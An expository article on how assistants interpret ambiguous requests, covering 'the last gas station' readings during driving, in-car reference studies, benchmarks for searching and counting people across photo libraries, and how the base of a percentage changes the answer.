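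To identify the last station used, an assistant also needs a record of where the car refuelled. An assistant in the car could infer this from a fuel gauge that rises while the car is parked at a station, and one on a phone might infer it from a card payment. An assistant with neither can still name the last station passed, but that is 70 km from the one where the driver left a wallet. This answer sounds as plausible as the correct one, so the driver may not notice the mistake.

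Which station is the last within range depends on an estimate of how far the car can still go. The answer is the station at km 240 for any range from 120 km to just under 170 km. If the true range is more than about 14 percent below the estimated 140 km, the car will run out of fuel before it gets there. An assistant that kept a fifth of the estimated range in reserve would move the limit to km 232 and name the station at km 180 instead.

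When fuel is low, the right station may be behind the car. With fuel for only 50 km, the car's limit is now km 170, so it can't reach the station at km 180. The formula instead gives the station at km 110, which is 10 km behind the car. This is useful advice, provided the assistant tells the driver to turn around.

Tense is a strong but inconclusive cue, since a driver might ask "Where was the last gas station again?" about a stop ahead that the assistant described earlier. The formula for choosing a reading combines the verb with the situation. Suppose only two readings are possible, and that before the driver speaks, the last station before the desert is three times as likely to be the topic as the last one passed. Suppose also that drivers say "was" nine times out of ten when they mean the station they passed, and "is" nine times out of ten when they mean the one before the desert.

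If the driver says "was", the products are 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 for the station already passed at km 110 and 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 for the one before the desert at km 180, so there is a 75 percent chance that the driver means the first. If the driver says "is", there is a 96 percent chance that the driver means the second.

### Why matching objects one at a time fails

An assistant can find "the white van" by checking each van separately against the description, but it can't find "the last van" this way, because which van is last depends on where the others are. This problem appears in a dataset of taxi instructions described in *Towards Understanding End-of-trip Instructions in a Taxi Ride Scenario* (Karkada, Manuvinakurike and Georgila, 2018). Crowd workers saw pictures of streets with a red cross on the road and wrote how they would tell a driver to stop there. The dataset has 1,069 descriptions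 of 324 computer-generated streets, seen from above, and 212 descriptions of 68 real streets.

A description such as "park the car in front of the cop car" contains an action, a direction and a referent. Karkada and colleagues recorded the distance and angle of the cross from the referent so that a system could learn how far away "next to" or "just past" usually is. They tested only whether a system could find the referent in the computer-generated streets when given the phrase that described it.

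Choosing at random among up to 16 objects would be right about 6 percent of the time. Matching the words in the phrase with object labels was right 47.5 percent of the time. Some matches failed because people wrote "cop car" or "sheriff's car" for an object labelled "police car". Comparing numerical representations of the meanings raised accuracy to 70.2 percent.

Karkada and colleagues state that their model can't resolve "the last car on the left" when several similar cars are present. It gives identical cars the same score and picks one at random. To resolve the phrase, it would have to select the cars on the left, order them along the street and take the one at the end. These are the steps in the formula, and ordinary code can carry them out once a model has identified the set, the order and the limit.

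### Referring to places outside a moving car

Drivers also ask about places they can see or have just seen. In *Designing and Evaluating In-Vehicle Temporal Decoupling Pointing System for Selecting External Object* (Pyun, Cho and colleagues, 2022), 11 drivers recorded 48.7 hours of video on their usual routes. Eight of them referred to things outside the car, usually with "that" or "there" and a small gesture. After passing a place, drivers and passengers switched from spatial to temporal order, calling it "that one earlier" or referring to it with "just now".

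Pyun and colleagues designed a control system for this situation, so that the driver doesn't have to describe or identify a place exactly while passing it. The driver points roughly at the place as it appears, and the system highlights the most likely candidate. Later, when the road is calmer, the driver can use a button on the steering wheel to confirm the choice or step back along the route to another place.

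A voice assistant has to handle the same delay without a button. *Situated Language Understanding at 25 Miles per Hour* (Misu, Raux and colleagues, 2014) studied this delay in real traffic with Townsurfer, an assistant built into a Honda. Fourteen drivers followed a half-hour route through Mountain View, California, and asked 399 usable questions about businesses they passed, such as "What is that Chinese restaurant on the left?" At 25 miles per hour, the car moved about 10 metres per second.

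In residential streets, when drivers said "left" or "right", the business they meant was on average 45 metres ahead as they began to speak and 22 metres ahead when the recogniser finished. The original system used the later position and gave priority to the closest business. It picked the correct one 43.1 percent of the time. Misu and colleagues then changed the system to use the car's position at the start of speech, learn from other drivers' questions where the intended businesses usually were, and remove candidates that didn't fit details such as "Chinese" or "yellow".

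Using the car's earlier position alone made no difference to accuracy, which was 42.9 percent, probably because the rule that the closest place is the most likely target works better once the car has moved nearer to it. The other two changes together raised accuracy to 62.2 percent, and adding the earlier position raised it to 67.2 percent. These figures are for human transcripts. With Google's speech recogniser of the time, accuracy was 60.3 percent.

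Adding head direction reduced accuracy from 73.8 to 68.4 percent for questions with "left" or "right". Misu and colleagues think drivers had already turned back to the road when they started speaking, and they suggested tracking the head over a longer period. More than half of the remaining errors came from descriptions that fitted several businesses, as when two yellow buildings stood side by side.

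The same delay can change which station is "last". At 120 km/h, a car travels 100 metres in three seconds. Suppose the car is 50 metres short of the station at km 110 when the driver starts asking about the last gas station, and the assistant receives the transcript three seconds later. The last station passed was at km 95 when the question began, but it is at km 110 by the time the transcript arrives. The assistant should therefore save the car's position when speech begins, although this matters only for questions asked very close to a station.

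### Head direction and speech in a 3D city

*Speak to the City* (Parchami, Saberpour and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that tracks a passenger's head over several seconds. Passengers can look around more freely than drivers. The researchers drove through Stuttgart and Sindelfingen in Germany with a 360-degree camera and recorded the car's position along with the video. Then 46 people sat in a parked car, watched the 24 minutes of video in a virtual-reality headset, and pressed a button whenever they wanted to ask or say something about a building. Afterwards they reviewed their recordings and marked on a map each building they had meant. This produced 2,256 usable queries.

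To find the candidates, the researchers placed a virtual camera in a 3D model of the city, at the car's recorded position and facing the same way as the participant's head. For each video frame from five seconds before the participant starts speaking until they stop, the camera sends out a grid of 100 straight lines, each up to one kilometre long. The system records every building the lines hit, its distance, how far it is from the centre of the view, and its name and type if the map has them.

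One part of the neural network turns the transcribed words into numbers that represent their meaning, and another does the same for the sequence of buildings. An attention mechanism then uses the words to weight each building. The network estimates a probability for each building each time it appears in the sequence, adds up the probabilities for each building, and selects the one with the highest total. A building that stays in view can therefore have a high total.

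| Version | Correct building ranked first (%) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 83.3 |
| Average of the probabilities instead of the sum | 80.1 |
| Words combined with distance and direction only at the end | 77.6 |
| Fixed random codes for buildings instead of learned ones | 77.6 |
| No speech | 76.3 |

The right building was among the top two 87.7 percent of the time, and an answer took 24 milliseconds on a workstation. Speech added only 7 points, which makes sense because comments such as "Wow, look at that building over there!" add little information to the direction of the head. Parchami and colleagues call this signal gaze, but the headset recorded the direction of the head, not the eyes.

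Accuracy on an unfamiliar street would probably be lower than 83 percent. That figure comes from validation data that the researchers also used to choose the final version of the model. The validation set contains about 230 queries, so the gain from speech is about 16 queries, and the smaller differences in the table could be chance. The researchers also split the data by query, so the same people and routes appear in both training and validation. The system learns a code for each building, which may help it memorize which buildings people tend to ask about. Using fixed codes instead lowered accuracy by almost 6 points, nearly as much as removing speech.

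The participants also never felt the car move. On a real road, vibration and errors in satellite positioning would make head direction less reliable. Even in this study, positioning errors sometimes put the virtual camera on the pavement or inside a building.

This system suits "What's that building?" better than "Where was the last gas station?" Its five-second memory covers about 60 metres at 45 km/h, the top of the usual speed range in the videos. In the route example, the last station passed is 10 km behind. Head direction doesn't help find a station that far back, so an assistant needs a map and either the route or a log of the trip.

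### The missing test

No published test seems to isolate the readings of "last", and the closest benchmarks cover broader skills. *LoCar* (2026) gives in-car assistants a single score for understanding context in navigation. Eleven models averaged 94 percent, and GPT-5.1 was among five that scored 98. These scores don't show whether a model can distinguish the last station passed from the last one within range. *Benchmarking Contextual Understanding for In-Car Conversational Systems* (2025) tests restaurant requests and mentions fuel stations only as a possible extension.

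CAR-bench could include such a test. According to *TRACE* (2026), the benchmark gives an assistant 58 tools and a simulated user. Some of its tasks are deliberately ambiguous, and the assistant should resolve the ambiguity from the available information, asking the user only if it can't.

The route example could serve as a test item because each reading leads to a different station, so the answer shows which reading the model chose. A tester could keep the road the same and change the tense ("was" to "is"), the fuel level or the preceding question. The model should earn a point only if it answers both the original and the changed version correctly. Otherwise, a model that always named the last station passed could score well without using the context.

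## Finding the right photos and counting the people in them

Once an assistant has worked out what "last" means, it can look up the answer in the navigation system's list of gas stations. A photo library has no list of people and whether they are wearing hats, so when a user with a wedding album open asks "What percentage of people are wearing hats?", the assistant has to build that list from the images before it can calculate the percentage.

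### From photos to a percentage

In principle, an assistant could give a language model every photo and ask for the percentage. Nguyen, Singh and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Personal AI Agent for Camera Roll VQA* that one high-definition photo takes up 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, so a library of several thousand photos could need up to 10 million. Many models can't accept that much input, and the rest become slower and less accurate when given it. Systems therefore divide the work into steps and can store some results, such as the faces in each photo, for later questions.

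| Step | Typical error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Select the photos | Leaving out the evening party, or adding another wedding | The calculation covers the wrong people |
| Detect people | Overlooking a half-hidden guest, or counting a face on a poster | The total is too low or too high |
| Match appearances | Treating one guest as two, or two sisters as one | The number of different people is wrong |
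| Check for hats | Taking a veil for a hat | The number of hats is wrong |
| Compute | Dividing by photos instead of people | The answer is to a different question |

An appearance is one person in one photo, so a guest in three photos makes three appearances. Later steps can't correct errors made in earlier ones, so even a perfect hat detector will miss a hat in a photo that the search didn't return.

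Counting people also involves deciding whom to include. In their survey *Object Counting Across Modalities*, Owusu and Sheshappanavar (2026) point out that one street scene has different correct counts for "vehicles", "parked cars" and "moving cars". Wedding photos may include waiters and passers-by as well as guests. Many detectors give each possible person a confidence score, remove overlapping detections, and count the remaining ones that score above a threshold. A low threshold includes blurred faces in the background that a high one leaves out.

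Missed hats and false detections can partly cancel out. Suppose 40 of 200 appearances include a hat, and the detector recognises 90 percent of hats but also reports a hat on 5 percent of bare heads. It reports 36 real hats and 8 false ones, or 22 percent instead of 20. If only 4 appearances included a hat, the same detector would report about 13, or nearly 7 percent instead of 2. False detections therefore distort the result most when what the user asks about is rare.

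### Finding one photo and finding all of them

Photo search often uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes for each photo and for the query. The model is trained to give matching text and images similar numbers, so the system can rank photos by their similarity to the query and return the top few. This works well when someone asks for a photo of their driving licence, because they need only one good result near the top.

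The same approach worked for many early questions about photo collections. *MemexQA* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2017) collected 20,860 questions, some beginning with "how many", about 13,591 personal photos. Its system retrieved the best matches and inferred an answer from them. The question writers marked an average of 1.6 photos as evidence for each answer, so a short list of results could often contain all the evidence needed.

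To answer the hats question, the assistant needs every relevant photo. If 250 photos in the wedding album show people and the search returns the best 50, it has found at most a fifth of them. Returning more results helps, but the assistant doesn't know how many relevant photos exist, so it can't tell when to stop.

A common score for image search hides this problem. Recall@1, as *SearchAD* (2026) explains, checks only whether the top result is relevant. That benchmark, which tests searches for rare objects in driving images, also uses a score called R-precision:

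R-precision = (relevant images among the top K results) / K

R-precision is the share of the top K results that are relevant, where K is the number of relevant images in the whole collection. If ten images show a cat, the score is the share of the top ten results that show one. A search that returns a cat first and none in the next nine results has a perfect Recall@1 but an R-precision of 10 percent.

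The missing photos also tend to be alike. *ProbeScout* (2026), which presents a search tool for people who analyse large image collections, notes that whole groups of similar images can rank too low to appear in the results. At a wedding, these might be photos of people on a dark dance floor or of guests from behind.

*DeepImageSearch* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find every photo that matches a query without being told how many there are. Its benchmark has 122 queries about the photo collections of 57 users, with up to about 2,000 photos each. In one example, a user wants the photos in which only the lead singer is on stage, from a concert with a blue-and-white logo. The logo and the singer appear in different photos, so the model has to identify the concert before it can pick out the right photos.

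The best model returned exactly the right set of photos for only 28.7 percent of the queries. This measure is strict because a query has about four matching photos on average, and a system with a 75 percent chance of finding each one independently would find all four only 32 percent of the time. Deng and colleagues also kept only queries that simple visual matching couldn't solve. The score doesn't show how often a model would get the hats question wrong, because a percentage can still be about right when a few photos are missing.

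### Queries that depend on personal context

When a user has the album open, the assistant can skip the search and process every photo in it. But users often describe the photos by person, place or event. In *OmniQuery*, Li, Zhang and Ma (2025) had 29 participants keep a month-long diary of the questions they wanted to ask about their photos, screenshots and videos. About three quarters of the 299 entries needed context beyond the content of a single item.

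One participant wanted to know which meat they had ordered the last time they visited "this Japanese BBQ restaurant". An assistant has to work out which restaurant "this" refers to and which visit was the most recent before it can look for the meat. Another participant asked "How many churches did I visit in Barcelona?" To answer, an assistant has to recognise when several photos show the same church, and perhaps distinguish churches the person visited from those they only saw from across the street.

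Li and colleagues' system adds context to each photo from other photos taken around the same time. For example, if several pictures show that the user was at a conference, the system can link a party photo from that week to the conference. Ten participants tried the system on their own collections and judged 71.5 percent of its answers correct.

Xu, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *PhotoBench*, measured which kinds of context cause the most trouble. They bought three people's albums, 3,582 photos in total, and used language models to write 1,188 queries about them. Experts checked the queries and the matching photos. Some queries, such as "cat under the car", need only visual content. Others need a date, a place or a person's identity, and some need a combination, such as a request for photos of the user's boyfriend on the beach at Shenzhen Bay.

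The researchers compared embedding search with agents, which are language models that call tools in several steps. The agents could search by visual similarity, filter by date and place, look up faces, and combine the results.

| Matching photos found in the top ten (%) | Embedding search | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Visual content only | 72 | 71 |
| Date or place only | 7 | 58 |
| Identity only | 12 | 75 |
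| Visual content and identity | 53 | 40 |
| Visual content, date or place, and identity | 51 | 38 |

These are averages over several models. Embedding search can't match a date or the name of a user's sister to pixels, so it fails when the query contains nothing else. It does better on the combined queries because the visual part is often enough to find the right photos. Given a request for photos of a particular person's birthday, for instance, it may retrieve photos of a cake without establishing whose birthday it was, which works only if the library contains few other birthdays.

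The agents did worse on combined queries partly because they applied every condition strictly. If each of three filters keeps 80 percent of the right photos and their mistakes are independent, about 51 percent pass all three. For Qwen3-235B, the agent with the best overall balance, adding the date and face tools to visual search slightly reduced the F1 score on the most complex queries, from 35.1 to 32.5. F1 combines precision (the share of returned photos that are right) and recall (the share of right photos that the system returns).

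Across all queries with a matching photo, Claude Opus 4.5 had a recall of 75 percent and a precision of 47 percent. Six unnamed flagship phones had recalls of 17 to 65 percent and precisions of 16 to 41 percent. A user who scrolls through the results can ignore the wrong photos. But if the assistant calculates a percentage from the results, it includes people from other occasions, and the user may never see those photos.

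Coordinating the tools better improves this considerably. Xu and colleagues also built a system that handles easy queries with simple rules and passes only difficult ones to an agent. It reached 67 percent precision and 70 percent recall with models small enough that they could plausibly run on a phone.

Some queries had no matching photo, such as one for beach sunsets from a summer when the user hadn't photographed a beach. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly returned nothing for only 13 percent of these queries, and OpenAI's o3 for 33 percent. The phones did so for 49 to 82 percent, but they also returned nothing for many queries that had matches. If the search for the hats question returns nothing, the assistant should say that it found no photos of the occasion. If it uses photos of another event instead, it will report a percentage for the wrong event.

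Most of the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and three albums can't represent all users. The recall figures may also be a little high, because the researchers identified the correct photos for each query by pooling the results of several search methods and having experts check them. A correct photo that all those methods missed would not lower recall.

### An agent that searches a camera roll

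PhotoBench ends when the system returns photos. Nguyen and colleagues tested the whole process, from question to answer, with camroll, a dataset published in June 2026. It contains 31,476 photos from 50 people and 2,500 questions, 50 for each person. Thirty people sold the researchers photos from their phones, and the other 20 had publicly shared photos they took between 2002 and 2014. Annotators looked through each collection and wrote questions they might ask if it were their own. About a quarter of the questions involve fine visual details, including counts and written text.

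Nguyen and colleagues also built an agent with a three-layer memory. The bottom layer holds the original photos. The middle layer holds captions written from the owner's point of view by a model that receives the owner's profile picture and information about the preceding photos. The top layer groups consecutive photos into events, such as a trip or a wedding, and summarizes each event. As the system goes through the library in order, a model decides whether each photo starts a new event, adds something to the current one, or leaves the summary unchanged.

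The agent has five tools. "Search" finds captions and events similar in meaning to the query, "grep" looks for exact words, and "list" filters by date or place. "Get" retrieves a full record, and "view" sends original photos to a model that can examine them. The agent can use "view" at most five times per question, with up to six photos each time.

Looking at thirty photos is enough to find out what someone ate at a wedding, but not to check every guest in 400 photos for a hat. The agent would have to rely on captions for the remaining photos, and a caption such as "me and my friends at the reception" doesn't show whether anyone wore a hat. To count the hats, the agent would need to look at more photos or use a system that had already checked every one.

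The researchers gave the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, different amounts of material to separate search errors from other errors. The questions came in two forms, multiple choice with three options and open-ended, and another model graded the open-ended answers from 0 to 10.

| Material | Multiple choice, correct (%) | Free answers (0–10) | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 30.0 | 0.0 | 50 |
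| Captions of all photos | 63.4 | 3.8 | 150,000 |
| All photos | 76.5 | 5.0 | 750,000 |
| Only the correct photos | 86.4 | 6.3 | 2,000 |
| Whatever the agent found | 70.5 | 4.1 | 3,200 |

Given all the photos, the model scored 10 points lower on multiple choice than when given only the correct ones, evidently because irrelevant photos make the question harder. The agent scored another 6 points lower but used less than a hundredth of the tokens. Claude Code, a general programming agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 54 percent with about 59,000 tokens, probably because it had no index of the photos and had to open files to find out what was in them.

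On the multiple-choice questions, the agent's evidence recall, the share of relevant items retrieved before answering, was 88.5 percent. The measure is generous because a photo counts as retrieved if the agent found the event that contains it, even if the agent never looked at the photo. It also excludes the 500 general questions about a person's life, for which the annotators marked no evidence. Some of these need the entire library, so they are the closest in the dataset to a hats question asked without an open album.

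The agent's score depended heavily on the language model. On free answers, it scored 5.8 with a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, 5.5 with GPT-5.2, 4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.9 with GPT-4o. All of these models now have successors, so the ranking is dated. But switching the agent from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro improved its score by more than giving Gemini 2.5 Flash every photo did. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, the agent scored 3.8 in a setup that ran entirely on the user's computer, which would keep the photos private.

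The researchers then sorted the agent's wrong answers by cause:

| Cause | Share of wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Found the right photos but never opened them | 24.7 |
| Stopped after one or two tool calls | 21.7 |
| Opened a right photo but still answered incorrectly | 17.5 |
| Failed to find all the right photos | 14.7 |
| Ran out of steps | 10.5 |
| Other, mainly questions without marked evidence | 10.9 |

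Nguyen and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the agent's decisions rather than poor vision. The table supports this, but it probably understates search failures. Each error has only one label, and the labels for stopping early and running out of steps take priority. If an agent searched once, found half the photos and answered, its error counts only as stopping early. This is an easy mistake to make with the hats question, because the first search will return some people and some hats, enough to calculate a percentage but not necessarily the right one.

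### Counting in one photo and in many

Once the assistant has the right photos, it has to count accurately. In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested counting with drawings of up to 20 triangles, circles or squares that didn't overlap. With one kind of shape, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the exact number 58 percent of the time and was off by 4 percent on average. With three kinds to count in one image, it was exactly right 30 percent of the time and off by 13 percent on average. An error of 4 percent hardly changes a percentage, but the hats question, like the test with three shapes, requires more than one count, since the assistant has to count both people and people with hats.

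Counting objects is much harder when they are spread over several images. In *More Images, More Problems?*, Das, Bulat and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called MIMIC from ordinary photographs with labelled objects. A model might receive ten photos and have to count all the dogs in them. The researchers varied how many photos contained the objects to be counted and how many were distractors containing none of them.

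When all the objects were in one photo, the open model LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 79 to 66.5 percent as the number of distractors rose from 1 to 34. When the objects were spread over two photos, adding distractors reduced accuracy from 75 to 12.5 percent. Larger totals could explain part of such a drop, but accuracy also fell in another test that spread the objects over more photos while keeping the number of objects and the total number of photos fixed.

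The models date from 2024, so these figures are out of date, but the researchers' explanation may still be useful. Accuracy rose when they shortened the input by averaging neighbouring image tokens, but not when they blurred the photos without shortening the input, so input length seems to be a large part of the problem. Fine-tuning on artificial multi-image tasks, together with changes to how the model compared images, also raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision from 30 to 51 percent on the counting task with fixed totals.

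An assistant can avoid much of this difficulty by having a model examine one photo at a time and using ordinary code to add up the results. That would give the right total in MIMIC, where the photos are unrelated and no dog appears twice, but in a wedding album it counts guests once for each photo they appear in, so the total is larger than the number of guests.

### Recognising the same person in different photos

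Suppose one photo shows Anna, Ben and Carla, and another shows Anna and Dev. To count the different people, the assistant has to subtract those who are in both:

people in either photo = people in photo 1 + people in photo 2 − people in both = 3 + 2 − 1 = 4

Simply adding the counts gives 5, and taking the larger count gives 3. The right answer requires recognising Anna.

*OneScene-Bench* (Suhas, Das and colleagues, October 2026) tests this ability with objects. It has 700 counting questions, each with two views of a real place. In some pairs, both views show the same objects, and in others, one view shows everything in the other and more. A model can answer both kinds correctly by reporting the larger count. This shortcut fails in the remaining pairs, where each view shows something the other doesn't.

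| Correct (%) | Same objects in both views | One view includes all the objects | Each view has extra objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.5 | 76.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.0 | 70.7 | 34.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 43.3 | 18.5 |

All twelve models in the study did worst when each view had extra objects, scoring from 4.5 to 50 percent. The researchers also asked four open models to count each view separately and compared those counts with the answer for both views together. On the hardest pairs, InternVL3.5-38B's answer for both views equalled the larger of its two separate counts 51 percent of the time and their sum 11 percent. A model that did the same with a wedding album would report the number of people in the most crowded photo instead of the number in the whole album.

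The difficulty of matching objects may not explain the entire gap. Without any images, Qwen3-VL-32B guessed the right number for 37.5 percent of the pairs with identical objects but only 7 percent of the pairs where each view had extra objects. The answers to the harder questions are evidently less predictable, perhaps because the numbers are larger, which would also make the objects harder to count. Longer reasoning didn't help. The version of Qwen3-VL-32B that reasons step by step scored 26.5 percent on the hardest pairs, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary version.

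To find photos of particular people, an assistant can use face clustering, which turns each detected face into a list of numbers and groups faces with similar numbers. Ideally, each group contains one person. In Xu and colleagues' tests, adding a tool based on such groups to visual search raised Qwen3-235B's F1 score on identity queries from 9 to 69, and also adding the date and place filter raised it to 90. These scores are close to a best case, because experts had labelled the groups with roles such as "spouse" and the queries were based on the same labels.

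Hats can interfere with this method too. A brim may hide or shade part of the face, so the system may group a guest's photos with a hat separately from those without one. It would then count the guest as two people, one who always wears a hat and one who never does. This would affect the percentage if the user wants a share of different people, but not if they want a share of appearances.

### When the missing photos are not random

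Suppose the relevant photos contain 200 appearances, and 40 of them, or 20 percent, include a hat. The assistant's search will usually miss some of the 200, and the effect on the percentage depends on which ones it misses.

| Search | Appearances found | With a hat | Reported percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds everything | 200 | 40 | 20 |
| Misses 40 at random | 160 | 32 | 20 |
| Misses 40, mostly with hats | 160 | 16 | 10 |
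| Looks for "people wearing hats" | 84 | 36 | 43 |

Random misses reduce both numbers by about the same proportion, so they usually shift the result by less than 3 percentage points. In the third row, the search misses 24 appearances with hats and 16 without, which halves the reported percentage. Evidence recall is 80 percent in both cases, so that score can't show whether the answer is right.

A short formula gives the reported share:

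reported share = p × h / [p × h + (1 − p) × b]

Here p is the true share with hats, h is the share of hat appearances the search finds, and b is the share of bare-headed appearances it finds. If h and b are equal, they cancel out and the reported share is p. In the third row, h is 0.4 and b is 0.9, so the reported share is 0.08 / 0.80, or 10 percent.

Ordinary causes could make h lower than b. A system that finds people by their faces may miss faces shaded by a hat brim. People also wear hats more often on sunny days, so if the search misses the outdoor photos, it also misses most of the hats.

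The last row shows the opposite mistake, with h at 0.9 and b at 0.3. Because the user's question contains the word "hats", an assistant may well search for hats and then divide by the number of people in the results. That search favours photos with hats, so its results are unsuitable for calculating a percentage. The assistant should select the photos by album, date or event, and check for hats only afterwards.

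If the assistant knows how many appearances it missed, it can at least give a range. In the third row, it has seen 16 hats and missed 40 appearances. If none of those included a hat, the true figure would be 16 out of 200, or 8 percent. If all of them did, it would be 56 out of 200, or 28 percent. The correct answer of 20 percent is within that range, but the range is too wide to be much use.

The assistant can avoid search errors in an album of a few hundred photos by checking every one. If the library is too large for that, a random sample is better than a list of the best matches. If the true share is 20 percent, the share in a random sample of 400 appearances will usually be within 4 percentage points of it, however large the library is. The margin is wider if the assistant samples whole photos, because people in the same photo tend to be dressed for the same weather.

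## What "percentage of people" is a percentage of

Even if the assistant has searched the right photos, found everyone in them and recognised every hat, it can't answer "What percentage of people are wearing hats?" until it has decided what to count and what to divide by. This choice is the query's aggregation scope, which consists of the items included in the calculation and the level at which the assistant groups them.

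### One album, six percentages

Suppose an album has ten photos, three of which show people. The first is a close-up of two children, Mia and Leo, both wearing hats. The second shows the eight adults, two of whom, Nora and Sam, are wearing hats. The third shows all ten guests, and only Mia is wearing a hat.

| Photo | People | Hats | Share with hats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 2 | 2 | 100 |
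| Adults | 8 | 2 | 25 |
| Everyone | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The album therefore has 20 appearances, 5 of them with a hat. These numbers give at least six percentages, and a user might mean any of them.

| Reading | Calculation | Answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of appearances (pooled) | (2 + 2 + 1) / (2 + 8 + 10) = 5/20 | 25 |
| Average of the photos' percentages | (100 + 25 + 10) / 3 | 45 |
| Different people who wear a hat at least once | 4/10 | 40 |
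| Different people who wear a hat whenever they appear | 1/10 | 10 |
| Photos of people in which most wear hats | 1/3 | 33 |
| All photos that show someone in a hat | 3/10 | 30 |

The last figure also answers a different request, "What percentage with people?", which most naturally asks for the share of photos that have anyone in them. The two shares are equal here because every photo of people includes a hat. If a speech recogniser transcribed "of people" as "with people", the question would be about photos instead of people, and 30 percent would look like a reasonable reply.

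The wording makes some readings more likely than others. The last two are unlikely, because a user who wanted to know about photos could easily have said "photos". "Are wearing" fits the pooled reading fairly well, since a person in a photo either is or isn't wearing a hat at that moment. But the phrase is best suited to a single scene. In one photo, the first four readings all give the same number, because everyone appears once and there is only one percentage to average. People can use the question for years without having to choose between those readings, until they ask it about an album.

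### Why the pooled and averaged figures differ

Pooling gives every appearance the same weight, while averaging gives every photo the same weight. The pooled figure is also an average of the photos' percentages, but one in which each photo counts in proportion to the number of people in it. The children's photo has 2 of the 20 appearances, the adults' photo 8 and the group photo 10:

pooled = 0.10 × 100% + 0.40 × 25% + 0.50 × 10% = 25%

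In the plain average, each photo has a weight of one third. The children's photo, where everyone has a hat, therefore counts more than three times as much as it does in the pooled figure.

The gap between the two has an exact formula. If n is the number of people in a photo and r is the share of them with hats, then

pooled = average + cov(n, r) / mean(n)

The covariance, cov(n, r), is the mean of n × r minus the product of their means, taken over the photos with people. In this album it is 5/3 − (20/3 × 0.45), or about −1.33. Dividing by the mean of 6.67 people per photo gives −0.20, which lowers the 45 percent to 25 percent. The covariance is negative because hats are most common in the smallest photo. If the number of people in a photo were unrelated to the share in hats, the two percentages would be equal.

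In real albums, the two are probably related. A photographer may move in close on someone with a striking hat, and may ask people to take their hats off for a group photo so their faces show.

The choice can reverse a comparison. A second album might also have three photos showing 2, 8 and 10 people, but with 0, 2 and 5 of them in hats. Its pooled figure is 35 percent and its average is 25 percent. An assistant that pools would say the second album has the higher percentage of people in hats, while one that averages would say the first does.

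Averages are also sensitive to photos with few people. If two children, Mia and Leo, had left their hats off in the close-up, the pooled figure would fall by 10 points, to 15 percent, but the average would fall by 33 points, to 12 percent.

For the seven photos without people, the percentage is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, so a program has to leave them out of the average. If it records them as zero instead, the average drops from 45 to 13.5 percent. The program would show no error message, and 13.5 percent would not look wrong to the user.

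### Which figure the user needs

A host who asked the guests to wear hats wants to know what share of them did. To find out, we count each guest once, which gives 40 percent. The number of photos taken of each guest doesn't matter for this figure, but it affects both of the other main figures. If the photographer had taken the children's photo ten times, the pooled figure would rise to 61 percent and the average to 86 percent, while the share of guests would stay at 40 percent.

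The pooled figure suits someone interested in the pictures themselves, such as a developer who wants to know how often a hat will interfere with face recognition. For that purpose, Mia's two appearances are two separate problems. Averaging makes sense when each photo stands for something that deserves equal weight. A family with one group photo from each year's reunion might ask what percentage of them usually wear hats, and they wouldn't want the year with sixty cousins to outweigh all the others.

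An assistant that can't reliably match faces across photos may count appearances instead of people. In this album, it would then tell a host 25 percent when the right answer for that host is 40. The host is unlikely to notice the error unless the reply gives both numbers behind the percentage, as in "a hat in 5 of 20 appearances".

### "75 percent of the women" and "75 percent women"

The assistant also has to identify the base, the group the percentage is taken from. Small differences in wording can change it. Suppose 40 women and 160 men apply to a company, which hires 30 of the women and 70 of the men. The company has hired 75 percent of the women, where the base is the 40 female applicants, but it has hired 30 percent women, where the base is all 100 people hired.

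Ahn and Sauerland (2015), in *The Grammar of Relative Measurement*, examined this contrast in several languages. Most work on measurement, they point out, had dealt only with absolute measures such as grams. "Thirty grams of gold" describes something that weighs thirty grams and is gold, and it makes no difference which of the two conditions comes first. "Percent" compares one quantity with another, so the order does matter. If R is the set named by the noun and S is the set described by the rest of the sentence, the two readings are

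ordinary = |R ∩ S| / |R|

reversed = |R ∩ S| / |S|

The vertical bars mean "the number of members in", and R ∩ S is the set of things in both R and S. Ahn and Sauerland call the ordinary reading "conservative", a term from logic.

In the hats album, R is the set of the children's appearances and S is the set of appearances with a hat. The children, Mia and Leo, appear four times in total, three times in a hat. Counted by appearance, 75 percent of the children are wearing hats (3 of 4), and 60 percent of the people wearing hats are children (3 of 5). An assistant that confused the two bases would be off by 15 percentage points even if it counted every appearance correctly.

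English marks the difference with "of" and "the", so "hired 30% of the locals" has the ordinary reading and "hired 30% locals" has the reversed one. French uses *des journalistes* for the ordinary reading and *de journalistes* for the reversed one. German changes the noun's grammatical case. In Mandarin, a single sentence can mean either that the company hired 30% of the locals or that 30% of the people it hired are local.

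This is a problem for speech recognition, because the French forms differ by one short vowel and the English ones by two small words. "Of people" at least makes the ordinary reading of the hats question the natural one, as long as the recognizer transcribes "of".

According to Ahn and Sauerland, the reversed reading also requires stress on the noun in every language they looked at, and in Mandarin that stress makes the reading available. When only part of the noun phrase is stressed, the unstressed part can stay in the base. In German, someone can say that two thirds "GERman women" attended a concert, stressing only "German", to mean that two thirds of the women who attended were from Germany.

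Suppose 60 people attended, 30 of them women and 20 of those women German. If the base is the women, the share is 20 of 30, or two thirds. If the stress covers the whole phrase "German women", the base is the entire audience and the share is 20 of 60, or one third. A transcript that doesn't mark stress is consistent with both readings, and, as the tests of spoken stress showed, many models would struggle to tell them apart even with the audio.

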